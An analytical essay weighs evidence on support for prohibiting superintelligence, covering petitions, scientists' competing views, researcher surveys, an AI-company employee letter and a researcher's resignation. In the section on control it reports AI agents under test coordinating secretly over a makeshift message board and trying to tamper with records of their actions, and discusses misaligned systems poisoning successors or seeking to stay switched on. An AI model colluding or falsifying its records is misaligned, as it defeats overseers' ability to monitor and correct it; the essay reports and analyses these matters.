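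Yet a broad ban could interfere with tools that the same people want. Moore asked for rapid development of AI that cures diseases, and Gordon-Levitt for AI that strengthens national security. A limit on computing power, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, could stop a laboratory from training a large drug-discovery model unless the law made an exception. Somebody would then have to check that the laboratory wasn't using the exception to build something else.

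Signatories may also disagree about enforcement. The preamble lists lost freedoms and civil liberties among the dangers of superintelligence, but enforcing a ban would require inspectors with access to data centres and some way to bind other countries. A signatory who distrusts concentrated power may find those inspectors alarming. A retired military commander might accept them but refuse any ban that China had not joined. Others may not want a ban in the strict sense. Prince Harry wrote that the test of progress is "not how fast we move, but how wisely we steer", which is at least as compatible with pacing development as with prohibiting it.

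### What the signatures are worth as evidence

Signatories select themselves, and the total does not show how many people read the statement and declined to sign. If 50 eminent scientists signed, the list would look the same whether the organisers had approached 60 or 1,000, although 50 out of 60 would suggest near-unanimity and 50 out of 1,000 a small minority. Researchers can distinguish these cases by surveying a known sample.

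Online names are also hard to check. The Future of Life Institute marks a signature as verified when it has been in direct contact with the person or found a public declaration of signing. It filters out spam and duplicates, and for every published signature it verifies an email address and has a member of its data team review the entry. These checks should stop crude automated fraud, but someone with a spare email address and a plausible invented name could probably pass them. It is unclear whether the checks cover the names that Ekō collected. The risk of a false signature is small for famous people, who would presumably have complained.

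People who write about the list can also make mistakes. Mowshowitz quotes Don Beyer, a sitting Democratic congressman, among the signers. But Beyer only urges developers and policymakers to consider the danger "raised by these leading thinkers", which sounds like praise from someone who didn't sign. The institute's newsletter also mentions only former members of Congress, so it is safer not to count him.

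Of the 134,015 signatories, only the AI researchers, a small part of the list, have expertise relevant to whether training methods can produce a controllable system. Mullen's time as chairman of the Joint Chiefs gives him some authority on how a dangerous technology affects relations between states, but none on that technical question. The other signatories have a better claim to a say on the statement's second condition, public buy-in, because people don't need technical knowledge to decide what kind of future they want. But a list of volunteers isn't a representative sample of the public, and the celebrities on it are even less typical.

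Signatures are also not binding. CBS News notes that when Elon Musk signed the 2023 pause letter, he was quietly founding a company to compete with the ones he wanted to pause.

The list is much stronger evidence against sweeping claims, because a single genuine signature is enough to refute one, however many people declined to sign. Hinton and Bengio signed, which counts against the claim that no serious AI scientist wants superintelligence prohibited. The claim that this is a left-wing cause is hard to square with the signatures of Bannon and Beck.

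The signatures also show that prominent people will take a public position despite the risk, which was greater for some than for others. An actor with no stake in the industry risked very little by signing. Moore and Bannon, however, were contradicting officials of an administration they generally supported. Transformer reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, had recently dismissed the idea of existential risk from AI. A week before the launch, David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". SiliconANGLE found two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic among the first signatories, and they took a more personal risk, since a ban would restrict their own employers.

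### Whether celebrities help

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI at the time, called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. TAG24 reports that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the institute of "doomerism" that would slow innovation and cede ground to China. Celebrity signatories make such a campaign easier to dismiss because few of them could answer a technical objection.

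The celebrity signatories also draw attention away from the scientists who signed. CBS News opened its report with Prince Harry and Meghan, and Transformer put Meghan's name first in its headline. AFP's Spanish report named Prince Harry in its first sentence and mentioned Hinton two paragraphs later. Someone who read only the headlines might learn that Harry and Meghan oppose superintelligence but not what worries the scientists.

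Tegmark says the argument had to reach people outside AI research. He told CBS News that earlier disputes were mostly "the nerds versus the nerds" and that the criticism had now gone mainstream. He doesn't expect companies caught in a race to stop by themselves, so he wants to stigmatise the race until the US government steps in.

If the aim is to create a stigma, it makes sense to recruit famous people, because a stigma depends on what large numbers of people think. Bannon and Beck can reach voters who have never heard of Bengio. But this political strategy would work equally well if the celebrities were wrong about the technology, so their signatures are evidence of how far the worry has spread and add almost nothing to the case that superintelligence is dangerous.

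Team Human's 2026 petition, *#TeamHuman*, relies on fame even more heavily. It is led by online creators, including Mark Rober and the channel Kurzgesagt, who together claim more than 300 million subscribers. Its supporters call for "a global slowdown through international agreements", so their signatures count as support for pacing rather than a ban. The organisers ask for a postal code so that they can send each signature to the signatory's representative, and the Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the names to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. A member of Congress can learn more from such a list than from a worldwide total because she can see how many signatories live in her district.

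## Where leading AI scientists disagree about a prohibition

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the neural-network research behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio have since called for a prohibition on superintelligence. LeCun considers the danger remote because he doesn't believe current methods lead to superintelligence. A layperson can't simply defer to the experts when they disagree, so it helps to know why they differ and how many of their colleagues share each view.

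### Scientists who want a prohibition

Hinton's case rests on uncertainty. In September 2026 he told BBC Newsnight that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He told a conference in Geneva that people do not know whether they can coexist with superintelligent AI, "but we are constructing it". Someone who accepts this argument can favour a ban without predicting a disaster, simply because they think developers shouldn't take an irreversible step before they know whether coexistence is possible.

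Bengio worries most about AI that can act on its own as well as answer questions. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that it is unacceptable to deploy models that people could use "against us or that could evade human control". That standard could rule out systems well short of superintelligence. His nonprofit, LawZero, is trying to build AI that makes predictions and explains things without pursuing goals of its own, so he objects more to advanced AI that acts on its own than to advanced AI in general.

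Stuart Russell makes the most cautious claims of the three about current AI. In *Doomsday tech*, an AFP report published by Prothom Alo, he compares people trying to foresee how a superintelligence might kill them to chimpanzees asked how humans could wipe them out. But he stresses that current AI does not pose this danger, and he thinks people who misuse AI are the greater risk for the next year or two.

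Some academics would go further than the statement these three signed. Common Dreams reports that Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, wants developers to "immediately stop training new frontier models" while governments negotiate an international halt with China.

### Scientists who doubt or oppose it

LeCun has argued for years that large language models, which learn mostly from text, lack a working model of the physical world and cannot plan well. He expects human-level AI to need a different design. In 2024 he compared urgent calls to control superintelligence to a demand in 1925 for rules on jet airliners that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans. He argued that engineers made jets reliable over decades of building and refinement, and that nobody could have written useful safety rules before the designs existed.

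Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He and LeCun campaigned against the 2023 pause letter. Ng argued that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and that letting them halt a technology they don't understand would damage competition and innovation.

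Andrew Ng accused large companies of promoting fears of extinction to win rules that would burden their open-source competitors. Geoffrey Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. This is a good answer to the claim that commercial motives explain all the warnings, though it doesn't show that the warnings are correct. Ng's suspicion is less plausible for a ban on superintelligence than for licensing, because a ban would restrict the biggest companies most.

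Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to a prohibition for different reasons. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, "normal" does not mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They argue that AI's effects will take decades to spread, because firms, hospitals and governments change slowly however fast the models improve. They expect people to keep control through familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. They also warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be normal.

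### Scientists who want limits short of a ban

Many scientists take the risk seriously without asking for a prohibition, and on 28 September 2026 Hinton and Bengio published a paper with some of them, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz.

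They want governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, to prepare ways to "pace and constrain" it, and to help society adapt. Companies would report standard metrics to governments and outside auditors, who might work inside the companies. Officials could also develop options for pausing particular research workloads in data centres.

One of the paper's proposals comes close to the 2025 statement. It suggests that governments consider making continued development depend on adequate safety measures, broader input from those affected, or a limit on how much capabilities can rise in a given period. The safety and consultation requirements resemble the statement's two conditions, but the statement would keep development illegal until its conditions were met, while the proposal would let a company continue as long as it complied. That difference probably helps explain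 how Pachocki and Clark could sign the paper. For Hinton and Bengio, the paper is better read as common ground with company scientists than as a retreat from supporting a ban.

OpenAI's head of research and Meta AI's chief scientist signed a July 2026 petition for tools to pace automated AI development, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that percentage predictions of doom are "absolutely unscientific" and that the situation is still controllable, but he urged governments to regulate in an "agile" way.

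| Camp | Is superintelligence near? | Could people control it? | Would a ban reduce the risk? | Would a ban cost too much? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition (Hinton, Bengio, Russell) | It may be | Nobody knows how yet | Yes, if it lasts until somebody does | No, given what is at stake |
| Pacing and limits (Chan and colleagues) | It may be, if AI automates AI research | Not reliably with current oversight | They propose conditions and limits instead | That depends on how governments design the rules |
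| Current methods fall short (LeCun, Ng) | No | Yes, as engineers develop the designs | No, there is nothing yet to ban | Yes, in lost research and competition |
| Normal technology (Narayanan, Kapoor) | The idea itself misleads | Yes, by familiar means | No, it would be brittle | Yes, it would concentrate power |

### Whether superintelligence is near

LeCun's objection is strongest against people who assume that bigger language models will be enough. It is weaker if AI systems can help researchers find the better design he thinks is missing, a possibility that Chan and colleagues examine. They estimate that once a system can do AI research at an expert level, the computing power available to one frontier developer today could run enough copies to equal at least millions of top human researchers, which would be a form of recursive self-improvement.

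Whether the process speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research effort, or *r*. Each advance makes the automated workforce more productive but also uses up some of the easier discoveries. If *r* is below 1, the second effect is larger and progress fades. At exactly 1, progress is constant, and above 1 it accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

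Several things could hinder an intelligence explosion. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, and fields such as biology depend on slow physical experiments. The estimates of *r* also rely on little data and simplified assumptions.

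LeCun could add that the estimates of *r* come from past progress, which may reveal little about how hard it is to invent a new kind of AI. I would not treat an *r* above 1 as evidence that superintelligence is close, and neither do Chan and colleagues, who claim only that there is a coherent path to it consistent with the evidence. But their argument weakens LeCun's comparison with jets. Regulators had decades to learn from each aircraft design, but they might have only months during an intelligence explosion, which could begin inside a company where outsiders wouldn't see it.

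### Whether people could control it

The worry about control grows as people leave the work to machines. Chan and colleagues argue that human researchers would lose the chance and the expertise to notice problems, and that a system with bad goals could "poison" the development of its successors. Their main example is the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had told about 1,200 agents to complete tests in isolation, but the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

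Narayanan and Kapoor's account is consistent with that incident. OpenAI paused its testing and strengthened the isolation, much as an airline grounds a plane after a fault. This approach works as long as people survive each failure and can learn from it, but supporters of a ban think people might not survive a failure with a superintelligence.

Critics also doubt the scenarios in which AI kills everyone. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon with a doctorate in microbiology, compares building a lethal virus to assembling Lego without instructions. He says the sequence, temperature and order of steps all have to be right, and one mistake ruins the result. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, replies that a superintelligent system could trick a person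 into doing the laboratory work.

Larsen's reply addresses the system's lack of hands but not Xing's main point, that biology is hard to get right even for people with hands. Xing gives a good reason to think such an attack would be slow and likely to fail, but no reason to think a far more capable designer could never succeed. A virus is also only one of the routes that Hinton and Russell describe.

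Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Her criticism is fair when applied to percentage estimates of the risk, since no experiment could show that the true risk was 2 percent rather than 10. But nobody can yet test a promise that superintelligence will be controllable either. The dispute is therefore about who has to prove their case, and a conditional prohibition puts that burden on the developers.

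### Whether a ban would reduce the risk

A scientist can accept the danger and still think a ban would fail. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that attempts to keep a technology from spreading are fragile, because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of using it keeps falling. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's defences so that no single failure is catastrophic.

Scher and colleagues answer that the most capable models need thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Under their proposed agreement, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, a set worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips.

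The agreement would restrict some AI research as well as count chips, because better algorithms let developers build a more capable model with the same computing power. Governments have already restricted research on nuclear and chemical weapons. The research restrictions are the weakest part of the plan, because a promising idea is much easier to hide than a large data centre. Scher and colleagues accept that new development methods could make the agreement less effective.

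Automated research makes the problem worse for both sides. If AI can quickly find more efficient methods, the case for stopping early is stronger, but a limit on computing power will also fail sooner. Resilience also becomes harder to achieve, because defences often take longer to build than threats. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

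Pacing has the same enforcement problem as a ban. An agreement to slow down needs a way to detect cheating, and Chan and colleagues recommend preparing one. Anyone who rejects a ban solely because China or a secret laboratory would ignore it should have similar doubts about international pacing.

### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Chan and colleagues think that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other technologies forward by years or decades. A long ban would delay those advances, and people would die of diseases that faster progress might have cured. Scher and colleagues concede this, and also that a ban would impose costs on industry and end the American lead in AI. They reply that people could keep using current systems, and that although bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology, superintelligence is uniquely dangerous. Whether that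 is persuasive depends mostly on the earlier questions, since someone who puts the risk of extinction near zero has little reason to accept the delay.

Abuse of power is harder to weigh because both sides cite it as a risk. A body that inspects data centres and restricts research could abuse its position, and Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule might let a government slow every company except the one it favours. They also fear that without any limits, whoever controls the best systems could outthink the courts, legislatures and rival states that are supposed to constrain them. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule but judge it smaller than the risk on the current path.

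For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier developers and universities in August and September 2025. Their most common concerns were concentration of power and progress hidden from the public. Twenty called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the interviewees disagreed about how to govern it, and some said certain remedies might be worse than the problem. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier developers.

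### What surveys of researchers show

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. Its 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), received responses from 2,778 researchers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* puts the number invited at about 20,000, which makes the response rate roughly 14 percent.

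*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered one version of a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

AI Impacts ran the next wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 2,052 people replied to invitations sent to 19,874 addresses, a response rate of 10 percent. After removing people invited by mistake, the researchers analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the same general question doubled to 10 percent, while the mean rose only to 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents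 put the risk at 10 percent or more.

Survey respondents' estimates of the chance of AI doom show serious concern but not agreement. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents gave 1 percent or less and another quarter gave 25 percent or more. One of his readers adds that some low estimates may assume that governments will ban or restrict the technology, which would make them a poor argument against restricting it.

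AI Impacts asked respondents which pace of global AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. A faster pace and a slower one each got 34 percent, and 29 percent chose the current speed. Support for "much slower" rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 9 percent. People can want slower progress without wanting a law to enforce it, so even the 9 percent can't be counted as supporters of a ban.

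The respondents now see a 50 percent chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, rather than by 2047 as they previously estimated. But when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The two questions describe similar achievements, so the 56-year gap is a good reason not to rely heavily on either date.

The low response rate is a bigger problem. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), told Scientific American that he declined the 2023 survey because many of its questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the results overstate the concern. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method, and different wordings of the extinction question gave similar results. This is evidence against the charge that one phrase produced the answer, but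 it doesn't show what non-respondents believe.

Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the median answer was around 50 percent. The AI Impacts sample is far less self-selected, but it probably includes too few researchers from frontier developers, who publish less than they once did. Those researchers may be more worried than their academic colleagues, so their underrepresentation could partly offset any bias from self-selection.

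In a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers, Karanam's team found that most were not concerned about an existential threat from AI (*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). This seems to contradict the evidence above. According to Portfolio, only 3 percent named an existential threat as their main concern in an open question, but a person can put the risk of extinction at 10 percent and still name disinformation first. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 percent saw AI-assisted false information as a substantial or extreme concern, and 46 percent said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

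Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that they fell into two groups, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) About 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such concepts. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them.

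In a 2025 AAAI survey with 475 respondents, about 70 percent opposed a proposal close to a conditional prohibition, which was to halt research aimed at AGI until there was a way to fully control it. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that most AI scientists want a ban, but the question was about AGI, which is less advanced than superintelligence, and the survey came before the incidents of summer 2026.

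More recent results point the other way. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which almost 40 percent favoured slowing. The articles may describe the same survey, in which case more than a tenth of respondents wanted to stop altogether.

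The Cybernews respondents also give some support to both LeCun and Hinton. About 52 percent thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, but 64 percent found it very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The survey had only 103 respondents, and its sample included people whose papers had not been peer reviewed, so these figures are too weak to overturn the AAAI result.

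### Who changed their mind in 2026

Hinton's warnings became more urgent. Common Dreams reported in November that he had recently warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, said in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Neither man had been a sceptic, so their statements show that worried scientists have become more worried, not that sceptics are changing their minds.

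LeCun, Ng, Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have moved towards a prohibition. A reversal by any of them would be more informative than another warning from Hinton, because it would mean the evidence had persuaded someone inclined to reject it. Bengio made such a change earlier. He once expected advanced AI to take decades or centuries, and now thinks it might take only a few years.

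## What employees of AI companies have signed and said

Employees of frontier AI developers can see how fast their companies are automating their own research, which outside scientists such as Hinton and LeCun have to guess. In July 2026 Nicholas Joseph, who leads Anthropic's work on pretraining, the computationally intensive stage that gives a model its basic knowledge, wrote that the models were doing more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. He did not know whether or where this would level off. But employees also have salaries and shares at stake, and only a small minority have said anything in public.

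### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Joseph was explaining why he had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argue that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the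 full letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day the list came out. It had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The rest came from at least six smaller groups of staff, at companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Thinking Machines. The blogger Simon Willison reported 1,324 signatories by early August, including Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now at Safe Superintelligence. Mowshowitz noted the conspicuous absence of Elon Musk's xAI.

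Signing was easy for some of these people because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. It may have been harder at Meta. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival companies' talk of doom on the same day, although his chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed. In 2023, Time had noted that no Meta employees signed the extinction statement. Almost a quarter of the signatories at launch, 267 people, withheld their names, so some probably saw a risk in signing even a letter this moderate.

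### Why a signature is not support for a ban

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Signing it means agreeing that governments should be able to slow AI development, but leaves open whether they should ever do so. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many signatories and told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause".

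Dean Ball had argued against the Statement on Superintelligence in his debate with Tegmark, and by July 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He signed the letter because he thought it would be negligent to have no plan for slowing down, though he did not know whether anyone would ever need one. His colleague Vie McCoy also signed, but said "I'm not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause. McCoy hopes for a future with many superintelligences.

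Other signatories doubted that pacing was necessary yet, or that it would work. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not consider the current pace dangerous, but thought automated research could make it so within a couple of years. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, warned that a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather governments planned pacing methodically than improvised it in a crisis. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines objected that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands, and he wanted time to design something better.

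A few employees came much closer to supporting a prohibition. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development", though even he was asking only for the option. David Clyde, also of OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them.

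The letter's wording allowed both people who might vote for a ban and people who would campaign against one to sign, so the total includes both groups. Mowshowitz thinks the word "stop" would have driven away a lot of signatories, and he admires the choice of "pace". Nate Soares wanted the letter to mention an option to stop before automated research "accelerates out of control", and he complained that the text was "softpedaling". Supporters of a ban still had a good reason to sign, because a ban would need much the same tools.

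### What share of the staff signed

On the evening of the launch, Andrew Trask made a rough estimate, quoted by Mowshowitz, of the share of each company's employees who had signed. He searched the letter's website for each company's name and divided the number of results by the company's headcount on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures counted | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
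| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

These percentages are approximate. A text search also finds a company's name in comments and job titles, so it can count one person twice. The Google signatures include people outside DeepMind, such as a security officer at Google Cloud, but the employee count of 10,219 is far too low to cover all of Google, so DeepMind's own share is probably below 1.9 percent. Trask left out Meta. Even if every signature added by early August had come from these three companies, their combined share would still be just under 5 percent.

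The estimate also uses total headcounts, which include recruiters and salespeople, some of whom signed, as well as the researchers who train models. Mowshowitz believes the organisers concentrated on senior people, and says that far more than 4 percent of the biggest names signed. The share of researchers who signed could therefore be much higher than the share in the table, but calculating it would require knowing how many researchers each company employs.

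Some of the other 96 percent may have thought the request too weak, and others may never have seen it or may avoid public statements on principle, so not signing does not imply opposition. A confidential survey of staff at each company that included a question about prohibition would be far more informative than more signatures.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, signed the July letter and resigned on 8 September. He had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a series of posts on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, the announcement drew more than 125 million views.

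Coxon claimed that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he adds that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reports his explanation of why people keep building AI despite the danger. He said many people at OpenAI have not fully absorbed it. He thinks people at Anthropic understand it well but expect nobody else to act responsibly, so they conclude that they must build such AI first.

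Mint reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was worried about what would happen as the pressure grew, because a company in a race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. His charge of irresponsibility is therefore mainly a judgement about taking part in the race at all, which an outsider could also make. His report of what colleagues say in private is more valuable but harder to check.

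Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he wanted more coordination between companies and suggested that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". This would only be a pause, but it would stop ordinary improvements that a ban on superintelligence would allow.

### How colleagues responded

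Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which aims to make an AI system's goals match what its developers intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Common Dreams reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, but considered the risk from present models low.

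Hubinger's remark about the plan is more useful to outsiders than his estimate, which is as uncertain as Hinton's. Someone in his job should know whether his employer has a plan, and he had an obvious reason not to say publicly that it didn't.

Alex Turner also agreed with Coxon, saying that many in the field think their own work could end in human extinction and that his job had been to look for ways to prevent this. He had less to lose than Hubinger because he had left Google DeepMind in June. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded. He called the pace "frankly terrifying" and said humanity would be lucky to find a safe path, but stressed that no single company or country could solve the problem. In his comment on the July letter, he had asked for more transparency about training and for the capacity to coordinate internationally, which he said might never be needed.

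None of the three asks for a ban in the remarks that Common Dreams quotes. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, who left DeepMind after seven years and turned down offers from other AI companies, doesn't ask for one either. He was mainly concerned about how much power these companies hold, which a badly designed ban could increase.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that month that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He was arguing against maximum speed, which a person can do while still wanting to reach superintelligence.

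### Employees who endorsed a prohibition

Far fewer employees have supported a ban by name. When Sanders and Casar presented their bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI, their supporters included some current employees of AI companies. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, names two of them.

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not play such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, stressed that he was not speaking for his employer. He considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path and said that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", a weaker commitment than the bill's permanent ban.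 Scholz had also signed the July letter, commenting that his company might be contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely.

SiliconANGLE counted only two current employees of AI companies among the signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence at its launch, though more may be among the many thousands who signed later. Amodei and Pachocki signed a request for pacing tools, but *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that by October 2025 no leader of an AI company had signed the statement's call for a prohibition.

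### Whether insiders exaggerate

A warning that a product could end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026). At $2 trillion, one millionth of the company would be worth $2 million. Ng's suspicion about rules that burden competitors could also apply to official pacing, since employees would gain if it held back their companies' challengers. People who already believe AI will transform the world are more likely to take a job building it, so employees' alarm may partly reflect who applies.

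Self-interest explains support for pacing much better than support for a ban, which could destroy much of the value of the companies' shares. Cerón Uribe and Scholz were arguing against their own financial interests. The same interests could also lead employees to understate the danger. Coxon says his senior colleagues do this when they talk to journalists.

People who reject the charge that these statements are marketing usually cite Coxon's resignation. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. This is good evidence that he meant what he said, since someone merely promoting Anthropic would have waited two more months.

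But Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI and has not disclosed their value. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that when asked about this at a Stanford event, he replied, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was "blood money". Mowshowitz later reported that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity. If he does, the financial objection to his testimony will be much weaker, though he could still be sincerely wrong about the technology.

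At Stanford, Coxon also said he was not sure he had been right to leave. He thought he might have had more influence if he had stayed to do safety research, and he did not rule out going back. Other employees may stay for the same reason, so outsiders can't infer from the small number of resignations that most staff are unworried. He also claimed that the companies voice insincere support for slowing down only because they fear a mass exodus of staff. If he is right, staff who want a ban have more bargaining power than one would infer from two names on a bill, but they would have to act together to use it.

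## Support among UK parliamentarians

By May 2026, 125 British legislators had signed a statement about the dangers of superintelligence, though the statement did not call for a ban. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support a bill to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI wrote both the statement and the bill.

### How ControlAI recruited its supporters

The campaign started in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. ControlAI (2026) says it began by writing to all lawmakers unsolicited. Politicians who replied received a briefing, in person or online, on the risk of human extinction from superintelligence. Staff then asked them to sign a short statement and to let ControlAI publish their names and photos on its website. After that, signatories might speak out in public, take part in a debate or propose an amendment, often with ControlAI's help.

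ControlAI did this with about three staff working on the UK Parliament, out of nine to fifteen in total, according to an assessment by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum. The two writers are not neutral, because they belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft.

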